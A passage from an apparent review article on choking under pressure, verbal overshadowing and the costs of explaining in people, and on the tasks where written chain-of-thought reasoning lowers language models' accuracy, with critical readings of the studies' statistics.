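Later results were mixed. Sullivan and colleagues report that in a 2013 study by Gray and a colleague, 20 expert batters hit fewer balls under pressure but were no better at answering questions about their swing than without it. In a 2015 study, 25 skilled golfers putted less accurately under pressure, and they answered questions about the club more accurately and questions about the hole less accurately, as explicit monitoring predicts. But across all the studies that used such questions, only 38 percent of effects showed more attention to the movement under pressure. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that some of the questions may have concerned a part of the movement that performers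 don't attend to when anxious.

### Being watched and being paid

*Choking Under Pressure: Multiple Routes to Skill Failure*, a 2011 article by Marci DeCaro and her colleagues, proposes that two different kinds of pressure draw attention towards a golf swing and away from a sum. Monitoring pressure comes from being watched and turns attention to the steps of the task. Outcome pressure comes from having something to win or lose and makes people worry about the result. Each should harm only the tasks that are vulnerable to its effect on attention.

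In the experiment, 130 students learned by trial and error to sort coloured symbols into two categories. Some categories followed a simple rule, such as putting all the red symbols in category A. People find such a rule by testing one idea after another, which takes working memory. Other categories depended on three features at once, in a way that is very hard to put into words. People seem to learn these gradually, without a rule.

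Some students then learned new categories for a $10 reward that a partner also stood to lose. Others learned them while an experimenter filmed them. The reward slowed learning of the simple rules but not of the three-feature categories, while filming slowed learning of only the three-feature categories. Both groups reported about the same amount of pressure, so it is unlikely that the results differed because one kind of pressure was stronger. The filmed students' answers also suggested that they tried more explicit rules on the three-feature categories, which had no simple rule. This is unusually direct evidence of how self-monitoring might do harm, because it shows what the students did differently.

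DeCaro and colleagues then had another 22 students learn three-feature categories on camera while watching for a particular letter on the screen. The camera no longer slowed their learning. It still slowed learning when the students instead had to rate their confidence in each choice, which drew attention to how they were choosing.

In a final experiment, students practised pressing keys in response to a moving square without being told that the square often followed a fixed 12-step sequence. The researchers scored their skill as

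$$\text{skill} = \frac{t_{\text{random}} - t_{\text{sequence}}}{t_{\text{random}}}$$

where $t$ is a student's median response time. Students pressed the keys about 10 percent faster in the sequence than in random order, whether they were working for money or under no pressure. On camera, they were only about 5 percent faster. The overall difference between the three groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this is weaker support than the results on categories.

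In a field hockey experiment reported in *Some pressures are more equal than others* (Henderson, Kavussanu and colleagues, 2024), players did worse in front of an audience or a camera but better when they could win money, which fits the proposal. Beilock and Carr's experiments fit less well. Their putters choked when they could win money for themselves and a partner, which is outcome pressure by DeCaro's definition and should not have harmed a practised stroke. The experimenter was also measuring every putt, and perhaps this felt more like an evaluation once money was involved. But that explanation makes it harder to tell in advance which kind of pressure a situation contains.

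### Does the extra attention cause the failure?

Explicit monitoring needs two things to be true. Pressure must increase attention to the movement, and this increase must make performance worse. If $a$ is the effect of pressure on attention and $b$ is the effect of attention on performance when pressure is held constant, then in a simple model the loss that runs through attention is

$$\text{loss through attention} = a \times b$$

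Suppose a golfer's putts finish 5 cm farther from the hole under pressure. If pressure also raises the golfer's score on an attention questionnaire by 2 points, and each point adds 1.5 cm to the distance, then attention accounts for 3 cm and something else must explain the other 2 cm. Psychologists call this calculation a mediation analysis.

Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 29 studies, with 904 participants, that put people under pressure and measured conscious motor processing, their term for paying attention to a movement or trying to control it. Conscious processing rose under pressure in 64 percent of the 56 effects. The evidence was stronger for everyday tasks such as standing and walking (79 percent) than for sport (48 percent). Some studies inferred conscious processing from changes in the movement. This measure is doubtful because fear might make someone move stiffly without making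 them think about moving.

The second step has much less support. Only six studies tested whether the rise in conscious processing was related to the change in performance. Five of the 12 effects they reported (42 percent) supported the link.

Those five are weaker evidence than they seem, because none involved a skilled athlete who got worse under pressure. Two come from a ball-bouncing task at which people improved under pressure, so we can learn little from them about choking. Two come from people who stood under a threat to their balance and swayed differently when they thought more about their posture. The last comes from novice golfers whose scores did not fall overall.

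The review reports no support among experts, but only two of the 12 effects came from experts. In a study of 50 golfers, putts finished closer to the hole under pressure and conscious processing fell. This fits the theory, but in the mediation analysis, greater effort and a faster heart rate accounted for the improvement. In a study of 53 tennis players, serves became less accurate under pressure, and distraction accounted for the decline in the mediation analysis. The review included no other formal mediation analyses, and conscious processing did not explain the effect of pressure in either of these two.

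The 42 percent figure is a count of results, and small studies often miss real effects. If the true correlation between the change in attention and the change in performance were 0.3, a study of 30 people, the average size in the review, would detect it only about 36 percent of the time. So a moderate link would produce a figure of roughly 42 percent. A link that existed only for some tasks might also produce it. Pressure itself made performance worse in only 53 percent of 80 effects, so in the rest there was no drop to explain.

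None of this refutes the experiments in which golfers putted worse because they were told to monitor the club. Sullivan and colleagues excluded experiments that manipulated attention directly, because they wanted to know whether pressure increases it without any instruction. Those experiments show that attention can harm a practised skill, but not that it causes people to fail under pressure.

A better test would keep the pressure but prevent the extra attention. Lewis and Linder's 1997 experiment comes close. As Beilock describes it, trained putters choked less under pressure when they counted backwards from 100 while putting. Distraction theory predicts the opposite, because counting also takes up working memory. The letter task in DeCaro's experiment similarly helped students on camera. Counting could also have stopped the golfers from worrying, so the result doesn't settle the cause,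 but it is better evidence than another correlation would be.

### Eight kinds of pressure

Researchers often combine money, competition and an audience to increase pressure. Henderson and colleagues note that such combinations have improved putting in one study, harmed it in another and made no difference in a third, all from the same laboratory. They therefore tested eight kinds of pressure separately. Each of 81 novices hit five 2-metre putts under every condition and then reported how much they had thought about their stroke.

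| Condition | Average distance from hole (cm) | Conscious processing score |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 34.1 | 3.37 |
| 15 seconds for all five putts | 46.0* | 2.77* |
| Putter with a rounded face | 42.1* | 3.66* |
| Filmed for golf professionals | 33.4 | 3.63* |
| Competing as part of a team | 27.9* | 3.71* |
| Trying to beat an earlier score | 28.9* | 3.65* |
| £1 for each putt holed, and a "wall of fame" | 30.1 | 3.71* |
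| £1 lost for each miss, and a "wall of shame" | 29.4* | 3.64* |
| Background noise | 31.6 | 3.47 |

An asterisk marks a difference from the condition with no added pressure.

Putts finished farther from the hole in only two conditions, the time limit and the rounded putter. Both made the task itself harder, so they are poor examples of choking. Three of the conditions that raised the stakes made the novices more accurate. This agrees with Beilock and Carr's finding that beginners do better under pressure, and with the idea that conscious control helps them.

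But the conscious processing scores don't explain the differences between conditions. The novices' scores were almost the same when they were filmed as when they tried to beat an earlier putting score, yet their putts finished about 4.5 cm farther from the hole on camera. They also holed fewer putts on camera than with no added pressure. The conscious processing scores are also hard to reconcile with DeCaro's proposal, because money and competition raised them as much as the camera did. If outcome pressure also turns attention to the movement, the two kinds of pressure are less distinct than the category experiments suggested. A study of skilled golfers under the same eight conditions would test explicit monitoring better, since the theory predicts that skilled golfers, unlike novices, should get worse.

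All these forms of pressure were mild. In Henderson's experiment, the largest rise in average heart rate was 3.4 beats per minute. *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline* (2026) notes that small payments and mild social evaluation rarely produce reactions like those of a pianist in front of competition judges. Its researchers created stronger pressure by asking people to succeed ten times in a row. Heart rates climbed faster and faster as the streak grew, and performance declined late in the streak.

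Pressure that strong may do harm in a third way. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* (2025), which introduced the streak method, describes an older theory that performance improves with physiological arousal up to a point and then gets worse. A person could then fail because their body was too agitated to carry out the movement well, whatever they were attending to. Most experiments on choking can't test this because they compare only two conditions, pressure and no pressure. If performance rises and then falls as pressure increases, two such experiments could find opposite effects just because one applied more pressure.

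## When does putting something into words impair people?

The golfers and batters in the experiments described so far said at most a word or two about what they were doing. In other studies, people wrote or talked at length about a face, a category or a putt before being tested on it, and in some of these studies they did worse afterwards. But people who just say their thoughts aloud while they work usually do about as well as people who work in silence, so using words can't be enough by itself to impair people.

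### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a photo line-up. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, is strange because going over something in your mind usually helps you remember it.

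Later studies found a smaller loss, averaging about 12 points in a 2001 meta-analysis. Even that may be too high, because the studies reported more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and a procedure Schooler had helped write. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance.

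The first round had two steps in the wrong order. In the experiment the researchers meant to copy, people watched the video, did an unrelated task for 20 minutes, wrote their description and went straight to the line-up. In the first round, people wrote the description before doing the unrelated task. One laboratory noticed the mistake. Before anyone had analysed the first results, the organisers decided to repeat the experiment in the right order, and 22 of the laboratories did so. The wrong order happened to match another of the 1990 experiments, apart from a longer wait, so both rounds can be compared with an original.

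| Order after the video | Loss in 1990 (points) | Loss in replication (points) | 95 percent interval | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, unrelated task, line-up | 22 | 4.0 | 0.9 to 7.2 | 31 |
| Unrelated task, description, line-up | 25 | 16.3 | 12.1 to 20.5 | 22 |

When the line-up came straight after the description, describing the robber led to about one fewer correct identification for every six witnesses. All 22 laboratories found a drop of between 11 and 29 percentage points. In the other order, the drop was four points, and none of the 31 laboratories could distinguish it from zero using its own data. Anyone who had only counted the laboratories' individual findings would have concluded that the effect did not exist.

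In the more harmful order, unlike in the other, people waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. Describing a face may put people in an unhelpful frame of mind that soon wears off. Or people who describe a face from a 20-minute-old memory may fill the gaps with guesses, and then remember the guesses. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Witnesses rarely describe a suspect immediately after a crime, and they usually don't see a line-up immediately after describing him, so overshadowing would be a minor problem for the police if the first explanation is right and a serious one if the second is.

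It is also unclear how much of the loss in accuracy is due to worse memory. The robber was in every line-up, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. Among people who answered wrongly, describers said "not present" more often than people who listed capitals, by about 15 percentage points in the second round. Suppose that out of 100 people who listed capitals, 50 picked the robber, 30 picked someone else and 20 said he wasn't there. Applying the replication's average differences, out of 100 describers, 34 would pick the robber, about 29 would pick someone else and 37 would say he wasn't there. Nearly all the extra mistakes would be "not present" answers. Describing the robber may therefore have made people more cautious as well as, or instead of, damaging their memory. Line-ups without the robber would help to test this, because "not present" would then be the correct answer.

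### When words fall short

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler proposed that describing a face creates a second, verbal memory that interferes with the visual one. The words "brown hair, thin face" might fit several men in a line-up whom the visual memory could tell apart.

This explanation predicts no harm when words capture something well, and Schooler's experiments found no harm when people recalled a spoken statement or solved logic problems. *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) lists wines, mushrooms and routes on a map among the things people have remembered less well after describing them.

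The effect should also depend on skill, and be worst for people who can tell two wines apart but lack the vocabulary to say how. In a 1996 experiment, describing a wine made drinkers of intermediate skill worse at recognising it. It made no significant difference to novices, who could neither taste nor describe the finer distinctions, or to experts, who could do both. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* reports that describing a fencing sequence also made intermediate fencers worse at recognising it later, but helped novices and had no effect on experts.

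"Intermediate" is a flexible label, though, so a researcher who finds harm in the middle group can always say that its members' perceptual skill exceeded their vocabulary. A mushroom experiment from 2004 is more convincing because the researchers created this imbalance themselves, by training some people to tell mushrooms apart by eye. Describing a mushroom made only the trained people worse at recognising it.

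### Looking for rules and reasons

Some things are hard to put into words because the learner never had a rule for them. The psychologist Arthur Reber studied this with artificial grammars, which are diagrams of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a permitted string. For example, if T leads from the start to a point where S can repeat any number of times before X leads to the finish, then TX, TSX and TSSSX are permitted but TXS is not. Real experiments use more complex diagrams. People study some permitted strings and then judge whether new strings belong with them. They do better than chance but can't say what they based their judgments on.

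Reber reported in 1976 that people did worse when he told them to look for the rules. Marte Fallshore and Schooler reported in 1993 that people also did worse when prompted to verbalise. Liu, Geng and colleagues gave a version of the task to language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), and they note that only some studies find harm from looking for rules. This evidence is therefore weaker than the face replication. The two instructions also differ, because a person can look for rules silently, and a wrong rule will mislead them whether or not they say it.

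*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) describes an experiment that separates the effect of explaining from that of talking. The experiment had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour and a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers". For some people, climate always matched the category, while for others it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles in every round. People could always sort the vehicles correctly by memorising all ten colours.

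After each guess, people saw the correct category and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. Half of them had to explain aloud why it might belong in that category, and the other half said aloud whatever they were thinking. They continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly in one round or completed 15 rounds.

When climate was misleading, 52 percent of the explainers never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When climate was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but that could have been chance. In both versions, the explainers did better on a later test of the climate features and worse on the colours. Explaining changed what they learned, which hurt them only when the pattern had exceptions.

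The pass mark makes the failures look worse than they were. Someone who always sorted by climate would have got eight out of ten right in every round and still counted as never having learned the categories. A computer error also destroyed nearly all the recordings of what people said, so the researchers couldn't check how much the think-aloud group explained without being asked.

The same problem appeared in a second experiment with different material, in which 164 people learned which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. Some explained each individual's behaviour as they studied it, and others only expected to explain it later. When age and personality were misleading guides, the explainers made about half a standard deviation more mistakes than the others. They were still making more mistakes on the exceptions in the fifth and last round.

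Both experiments come from one group, but other researchers have found comparable trade-offs. Kirsten Berthold and her colleagues reported in 2011 that prompting students to explain concepts improved their understanding of the concepts but made them worse at learning the procedure.

### Thinking hard about a choice

In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that people choosing between options with many features, such as flats, could choose worse after thinking carefully than after a few minutes of distraction. He argued that people can consciously consider only a few features at a time, but unconsciously keep weighing all of them.

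The finding that distraction leads to better choices has held up badly. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated one of Dijksterhuis's later studies with 98 students and did not find the effect. Combining 17 experiments also gave little evidence of an advantage. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the effect and reported further failures. After a larger meta-analysis and a large replication, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, concluded that there was no reliable support for it. Some researchers had suggested that doctors might make better diagnoses after a distraction, but *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) describes the published evidence for this as inconsistent.

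Even a solid result would have shown little about the effect of putting thoughts into words, because people can deliberate silently. But asking people for reasons can lead them to look for the option they can best justify instead of the best one, an idea that goes back to work by Timothy Wilson and Schooler in 1991. Someone asked to explain a choice of jam, for example, may pick the one that is easiest to defend over the one that tastes best.

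### Describing a putt before repeating it

In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested verbal overshadowing in golf putting. They had 80 golfers practise a 183 cm putt until they holed three in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of the putt, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. Everyone then putted until they had again holed three in a row. Among the better golfers, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference for the weaker golfers.

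"Twice as many attempts" sounds as if the golfers had lost half their skill, but the measure magnifies small changes. If a golfer holes each putt with probability $p$, and one putt does not affect the next, the average number of putts needed for three in a row is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^3}$$

A golfer who holes 70 percent of putts needs 6.4 putts on average to make three in a row, while one who holes 52 percent needs 12.7. A fall from 70 to 52 percent is still large, but the count also depends heavily on luck, since a single miss means starting the streak again. The better golfers were also not experts, as they averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, when par is usually about 36.

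Flegal and Anderson offered two explanations after seeing the results. Describing the putt may activate factual memories, which compete with the stored procedure. Or golfers may keep thinking about what they described and try to control it.

Either explanation suggests that putting a skill into words should not impair beginners, because they have no automatic skill to disrupt. Chauvel and colleagues tested 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned to putt from short distances and seldom missed. The other half learned from longer distances and missed about half their putts. Missing that often leads people to try out more explicit ideas about how to putt. Half of each group then spent three minutes writing down what they had attended to, while the rest did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm.

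Writing made no significant difference to people who had learned with few misses. Among those who had learned with many misses, the puzzle group holed between five and six more putts than before, while the writers holed two or three more. Part of that gap arose because the writers happened to be putting slightly better beforehand. In the final block, the writers averaged 28.8 holed putts and the puzzle group 30.5.

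Chauvel and colleagues conclude that putting a skill into words changes explicit knowledge but not procedural knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of what Flegal and Anderson proposed. In *Distinguishing the effects of verbalizing a skill on performance and learning*, Rhoads (2019) tested novice and skilled participants and found no effect on performance, either immediately or after a delay. Rhoads suggests that the participants may have had too little explicit knowledge for describing the skill to impair them. That would fit Chauvel's account, but it is also a convenient way to explain a null result. Given one large effect, one modest effect and one null result, describing a putt probably does less harm than the 2008 experiment suggested.

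### Saying what you are already thinking

Psychologists also have people talk during a task to find out how they do it. This method would be of little use if talking changed how people think. In work that began in 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when talking should change people's thinking and when it shouldn't.

Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head may already be thinking "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two", so saying it aloud adds almost no work. A chess player who pictures a position has to find words for it, which takes time but doesn't require any new information. Ericsson and Simon counted both as thinking aloud.

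They put requests to explain or describe in a separate category. If a researcher asks why the person started with the units, the person has to recall or work out a reason that wasn't part of the calculation, which takes attention away from the sum. Asking someone to describe every detail of something has the same effect, because they have to look for details they weren't thinking about.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, though thinking aloud tended to make people slower. Instructions to describe or explain improved performance on average.

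Ericsson was testing his own theory, and the average effect can be near zero even if thinking aloud affects performance on some tasks. Some researchers have reported that it hinders people on insight problems, where the answer tends to come suddenly and people can't say how they reached it. Still, if speaking generally made performance much worse, this many studies would probably have shown it.

Ericsson also helped run the most relevant test in golf. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* reports on 52 golfers who putted from 101 and 203 cm. The researchers first trained them to voice their thoughts and corrected them until they stopped adding explanations. They then thought aloud on four-fifths of their putts and stayed silent on the rest. They took 22.4 seconds per putt when talking and 17.9 when silent, but holed about the same proportion.

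The accuracy result is reassuring but imprecise, because each golfer made only eight silent putts. By a rough calculation that treats every putt as independent, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point drop in the share of putts holed.

The study also bears on Beilock and Carr's finding that experienced golfers remembered less than novices about their last putt. Beilock and Carr had asked for a description that would let a friend make the same putt, and a golfer who is trying to teach may leave out some thoughts and add others from old lessons. When golfers in the newer study simply voiced their thoughts, the more skilled ones reported about six relevant thoughts per putt and the less skilled about four. Some of the extra thoughts were about strategy, such as the distance and line of the putt. Both groups averaged less than one thought per putt about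 the mechanics of the stroke, so the result is compatible with experts not consciously controlling the movement.

### What the instructions change

The harm in these studies more likely comes from what the instructions made people think about than from the use of words itself. If using words were enough to cause the harm, the comparison groups should have been impaired too, because they also used words. In the face experiments they wrote about capitals, and in Flegal and Anderson's study they did a verbal task. In the experiment with the vehicles, both groups talked about the same objects for the same seven seconds, and differed only in whether they were asked for an explanation.

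Ericsson (2002) applied this distinction to verbal overshadowing, contrasting the usual instructions with free expression of one's thoughts. The two can differ greatly. In the face replication, participants had to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep writing for the full five minutes. Few of them would otherwise have spent that time thinking about details such as the shape of his ears.

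A change of focus isn't always harmful, since explaining helps on average. It should do harm when the task depends on something the new focus leaves out, such as the colour of one particular vehicle. The vehicle experiment supports this well because the researchers tested which features people had learned. For faces it is still an inference, because the replication did not measure what people who had described the face had in mind when they looked at the line-up, and some of them may just have become more cautious.

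The golf studies are also hard to compare directly, because they differed in timing as well as instruction. Golfers in the think-aloud study talked while they putted, whereas Flegal and Anderson's golfers described the putt afterwards and then tried to repeat it. A more convincing test would give both instructions to similar golfers at the same point in the task.

Talking freely while performing also takes time. The golfers who thought aloud took about a quarter longer per putt, which did no harm because the ball was lying still. A batter who thought aloud would probably miss more pitches, whatever the thoughts were about.

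## On which tasks does written reasoning lower a model's accuracy?

Written reasoning makes language models far more accurate at mathematics and other tasks with exact steps, changes little on most others, and lowers accuracy on some. Models released in 2024 showed the largest losses, on tasks that psychologists first designed for people. Newer studies mostly report smaller losses, which appear when a model has to read an image, track what several people believe, or follow an exact rule about the format of its answer.

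### The general pattern

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer. On average, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects through a series of moves. It added 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

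Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, showed the same pattern. Written reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on school word problems, but by little or nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, up to 95 percent of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

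Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks as a success, because a chain of thought also uses more compute than a direct answer. A fair comparison would use the same compute for direct answers, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

An average effect near zero could mean that reasoning made no difference, or that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on 25 tasks. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 46 to 69 percent in one model and from 52 to 77 percent in the other, but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Sprague and colleagues found no feature of their non-mathematical questions that predicted when reasoning would help.

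### Grammars, faces and exceptions

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues used psychology to make such predictions. They gave models from 2024 six kinds of task on which psychologists had reported that thinking in words makes people worse. Each model either gave a direct answer, which the researchers cut off after 10 tokens, or reasoned in writing first.

The first task was learning an artificial grammar. A model saw 15 strings of letters that followed the grammar's rules and had to say whether a new string did too. The test had 4,400 problems from 100 grammars. Half of the new strings broke the rules by a single letter, so guessing would score 50 percent.

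In the second task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of features such as age, eye colour and hair type, so a short description couldn't distinguish them. Guessing would score 20 percent.

| Percent correct | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
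| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | not tested | not tested |

Written reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the grammars by 23 points, and the loss was hard to remove. It was about as large when the model's output was made more random. It shrank to between 12 and 17 points on simpler grammars and disappeared only on the very simplest, where GPT-4o got everything right with or without reasoning. On a set of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent when it answered directly, 62.5 percent with ordinary written reasoning, and 64.6 percent with a more elaborate method in which it wrote five different ideas and then voted for the best.

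No other model lost nearly as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning, and three Llama models not shown in the table lost about two points each, from scores that were already close to chance.

In the one full transcript that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4o rejected a permitted string for having six letters, writing that all the examples had seven. In fact, nine of the 15 examples had five or six. The model was wrong about text in its prompt, but one transcript can't show how common such mistakes were.

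All six vision models did worse at matching faces when they reasoned first. Accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points for the four models in the table. The other two, both versions of an open model called InternVL2, scored below 20 percent even with direct answers. The weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person, so the drops for those two are weak evidence that reasoning lowers accuracy.

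Unlike the witnesses to the bank robbery, the model had the first picture available throughout, so reasoning can't have damaged its memory of the face. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on a version intended to be easier, in which the candidates had different descriptions. Words should have been more useful there, but reasoning lowered accuracy from 61 to 32 percent, a larger drop than before. The larger drop is odd if reasoning does harm because faces are hard to describe. It is also odd that this version wasn't easier for GPT-4o.

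The third task adapted the vehicle experiment in which people who explained each example learned more slowly. Each vehicle had a unique licence plate instead of a unique colour, and the models reasoned before each guess instead of explaining the answer afterwards. The climate clue was again wrong for about two vehicles in ten.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to get all ten vehicles right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, its accuracy stalled at about 80 percent, the score for following the climate clue every time. Reasoning first also raised the average from 2.3 rounds to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Every earlier vehicle and its correct class stayed in the conversation, so from the second round on, a model only had to look up the plate.

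This loss disappeared when the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on the plate and check whether it had seen that plate before. With this hint, it sorted every list correctly in the second round, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o could therefore reach the right answers by reasoning, but by default it reasoned about the wrong feature. The hint gives away the solution, so it is useful only to someone who already knows which feature matters. On the grammars, telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters raised its score with reasoning to only 68.4 percent.

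### Three tasks where models did not follow people

On the other three tasks, the models showed no consistent loss.

One task tested whether people and models notice that two statements contradict each other. People get worse at this if they first explain how both statements could be true, but GPT-4o got much better when it reasoned first. On sentences from two standard collections, it scored little more than the 50 percent expected from guessing when it answered directly, and about 94 percent when it reasoned. Llama 3.1 70B gained 26 to 32 points on the same sentences, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost between 4 and 8. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while the models had seen plenty of it.

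Another task was to work out how full a glass must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as in a second glass. People do better when they imagine tilting the glass than when they think it through in words. With written reasoning, the models' scores changed by between a gain of 2 points and a loss of 8, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test had only 100 problems, and the models scored 31 to 42 percent, where guessing would give 25, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

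The last task was choosing the best of four flats, each described by 80 features. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the flats were in quality. Claude 3 Opus improved by 1 to 15 points, and GPT-4o hardly changed except on the easiest choices. Liu and colleagues count this as a difference between people and models, which they attribute to the models' ability to reread all the features. But the finding that deliberation worsens people's choices has replicated poorly, so it may not harm people on this task either.

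In an apparent exception, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at choosing flats fell from 42 to 6 percent on the hardest choices when it reasoned in writing. This drop doesn't show that reasoning led the model to prefer worse flats, because it often reasoned at length and then failed to return an answer. Those failures are still a real problem for users.

### Are these tasks unusual?

Losses on three tasks out of six could be due to chance, since reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks too. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their 50 results with 378 earlier ones from Sprague's group. They drew 50 of the earlier results at random, recorded the average change, and repeated this 100,000 times. None of the random sets had as large an average loss as Liu's 50 results, and only 11 had at least as many individual losses.

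Three features of the test make this result weaker than it looks. First, the 378 comparisons include a lot of mathematics, where reasoning helps most, so reasoning would look bad by comparison on almost any set of non-mathematical tasks. A comparison with only Sprague's non-mathematical tasks would have been fairer.

Second, some of the 50 results don't measure what they should. In three of them, Llama failed to name a flat. Another, the most quoted number in the paper, is a 36.3-point drop on the grammars that compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0 percent. The researchers used GPT-4o for comparison because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own drop of 31.5 points on 440 problems is nearly as large, and it is better evidence because both scores come from the same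 model.

These few results have a large effect on the average. If we leave out the vehicle task, which has a different main measure, the other 47 results average a loss of about 0.3 points. If we also leave out the o1-preview comparison and Llama's three results on the flats task, the average becomes a gain of about 2.8 points.

Third, the results are not independent. Fifteen of the 50 come from the logic task, where five models each answered three similar sets of questions. Drawing 50 earlier results one by one ignores this, which makes a chance result look less likely than it is.

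Although the individual accuracy losses on grammars, faces and exceptions still stand, since they came from thousands of problems and, in most cases, several models, this weakens the general claim that human failures are a good guide to where models fail. Human failures predicted model failures in three of six tasks, which makes them useful for finding examples but a poor basis for deciding whether to use reasoning on a new task.

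Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these six tasks on the leading models of 2026, so we don't know whether the losses persist. The nearest study is *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), which taught artificial grammars to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini, a small reasoning model. This fits the earlier result, but it has the same flaw as the o1-preview comparison, because the models differ in other ways besides reasoning. A proper rerun is also harder now because, as Ariel and colleagues note, developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

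### Reading images

Newer work on images fits the face-matching result better than one might expect from such an artificial task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 kinds of task that combine pictures and text. For 14 models without special training in reasoning, a chain of thought changed average accuracy as follows:

| Task | Change with reasoning (points) |
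|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Locating an object in the picture | −4.6 |
| Answering from general knowledge about the picture | −3.3 |
| Science problems | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics problems | +6.1 |

Written reasoning helped when models had to use the picture for a calculation or a longer argument, and hurt when they could more or less see the answer in the picture. On logic puzzles and tasks that required following a procedure, it tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

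Spatial questions about images, such as which of two objects is nearer, require both visual perception and reasoning. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of these questions in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. Prompts that asked for written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. For example, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, fell from 62.7 to 59.7 percent.

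The same researchers tested eight reasoning models that other groups had built from this one. Six were 0.1 to 1.8 points more accurate when they answered without reasoning. One of the other two, GThinker, appeared to gain 23 points from reasoning, but only because it often produced malformed or blank output when asked to answer without it.

Asking for written reasoning changed the scores of the five OpenAI models by at most 1.3 points in either direction. GPT-5, for example, scored 69.0 percent with that prompt and 69.7 percent with the plain one. The plain prompt didn't forbid reasoning, though, so these models may have reasoned in both conditions. The word "consistently" in the paper's summary fits the open models much better than OpenAI's.

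The worst effect in the study appeared when Kancheti and colleagues replaced each picture with a plain grey one and added the option "cannot determine", which was then always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76 percent of the time when it answered without reasoning and 43 percent when it reasoned. One of the reasoning models described a cave at the bottom of a blank picture, with trees above it, and based its answer on that description. Describing things that aren't there is a more serious problem than a 3-point loss of accuracy, which may not matter much in casual uses.

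### Working out what people believe

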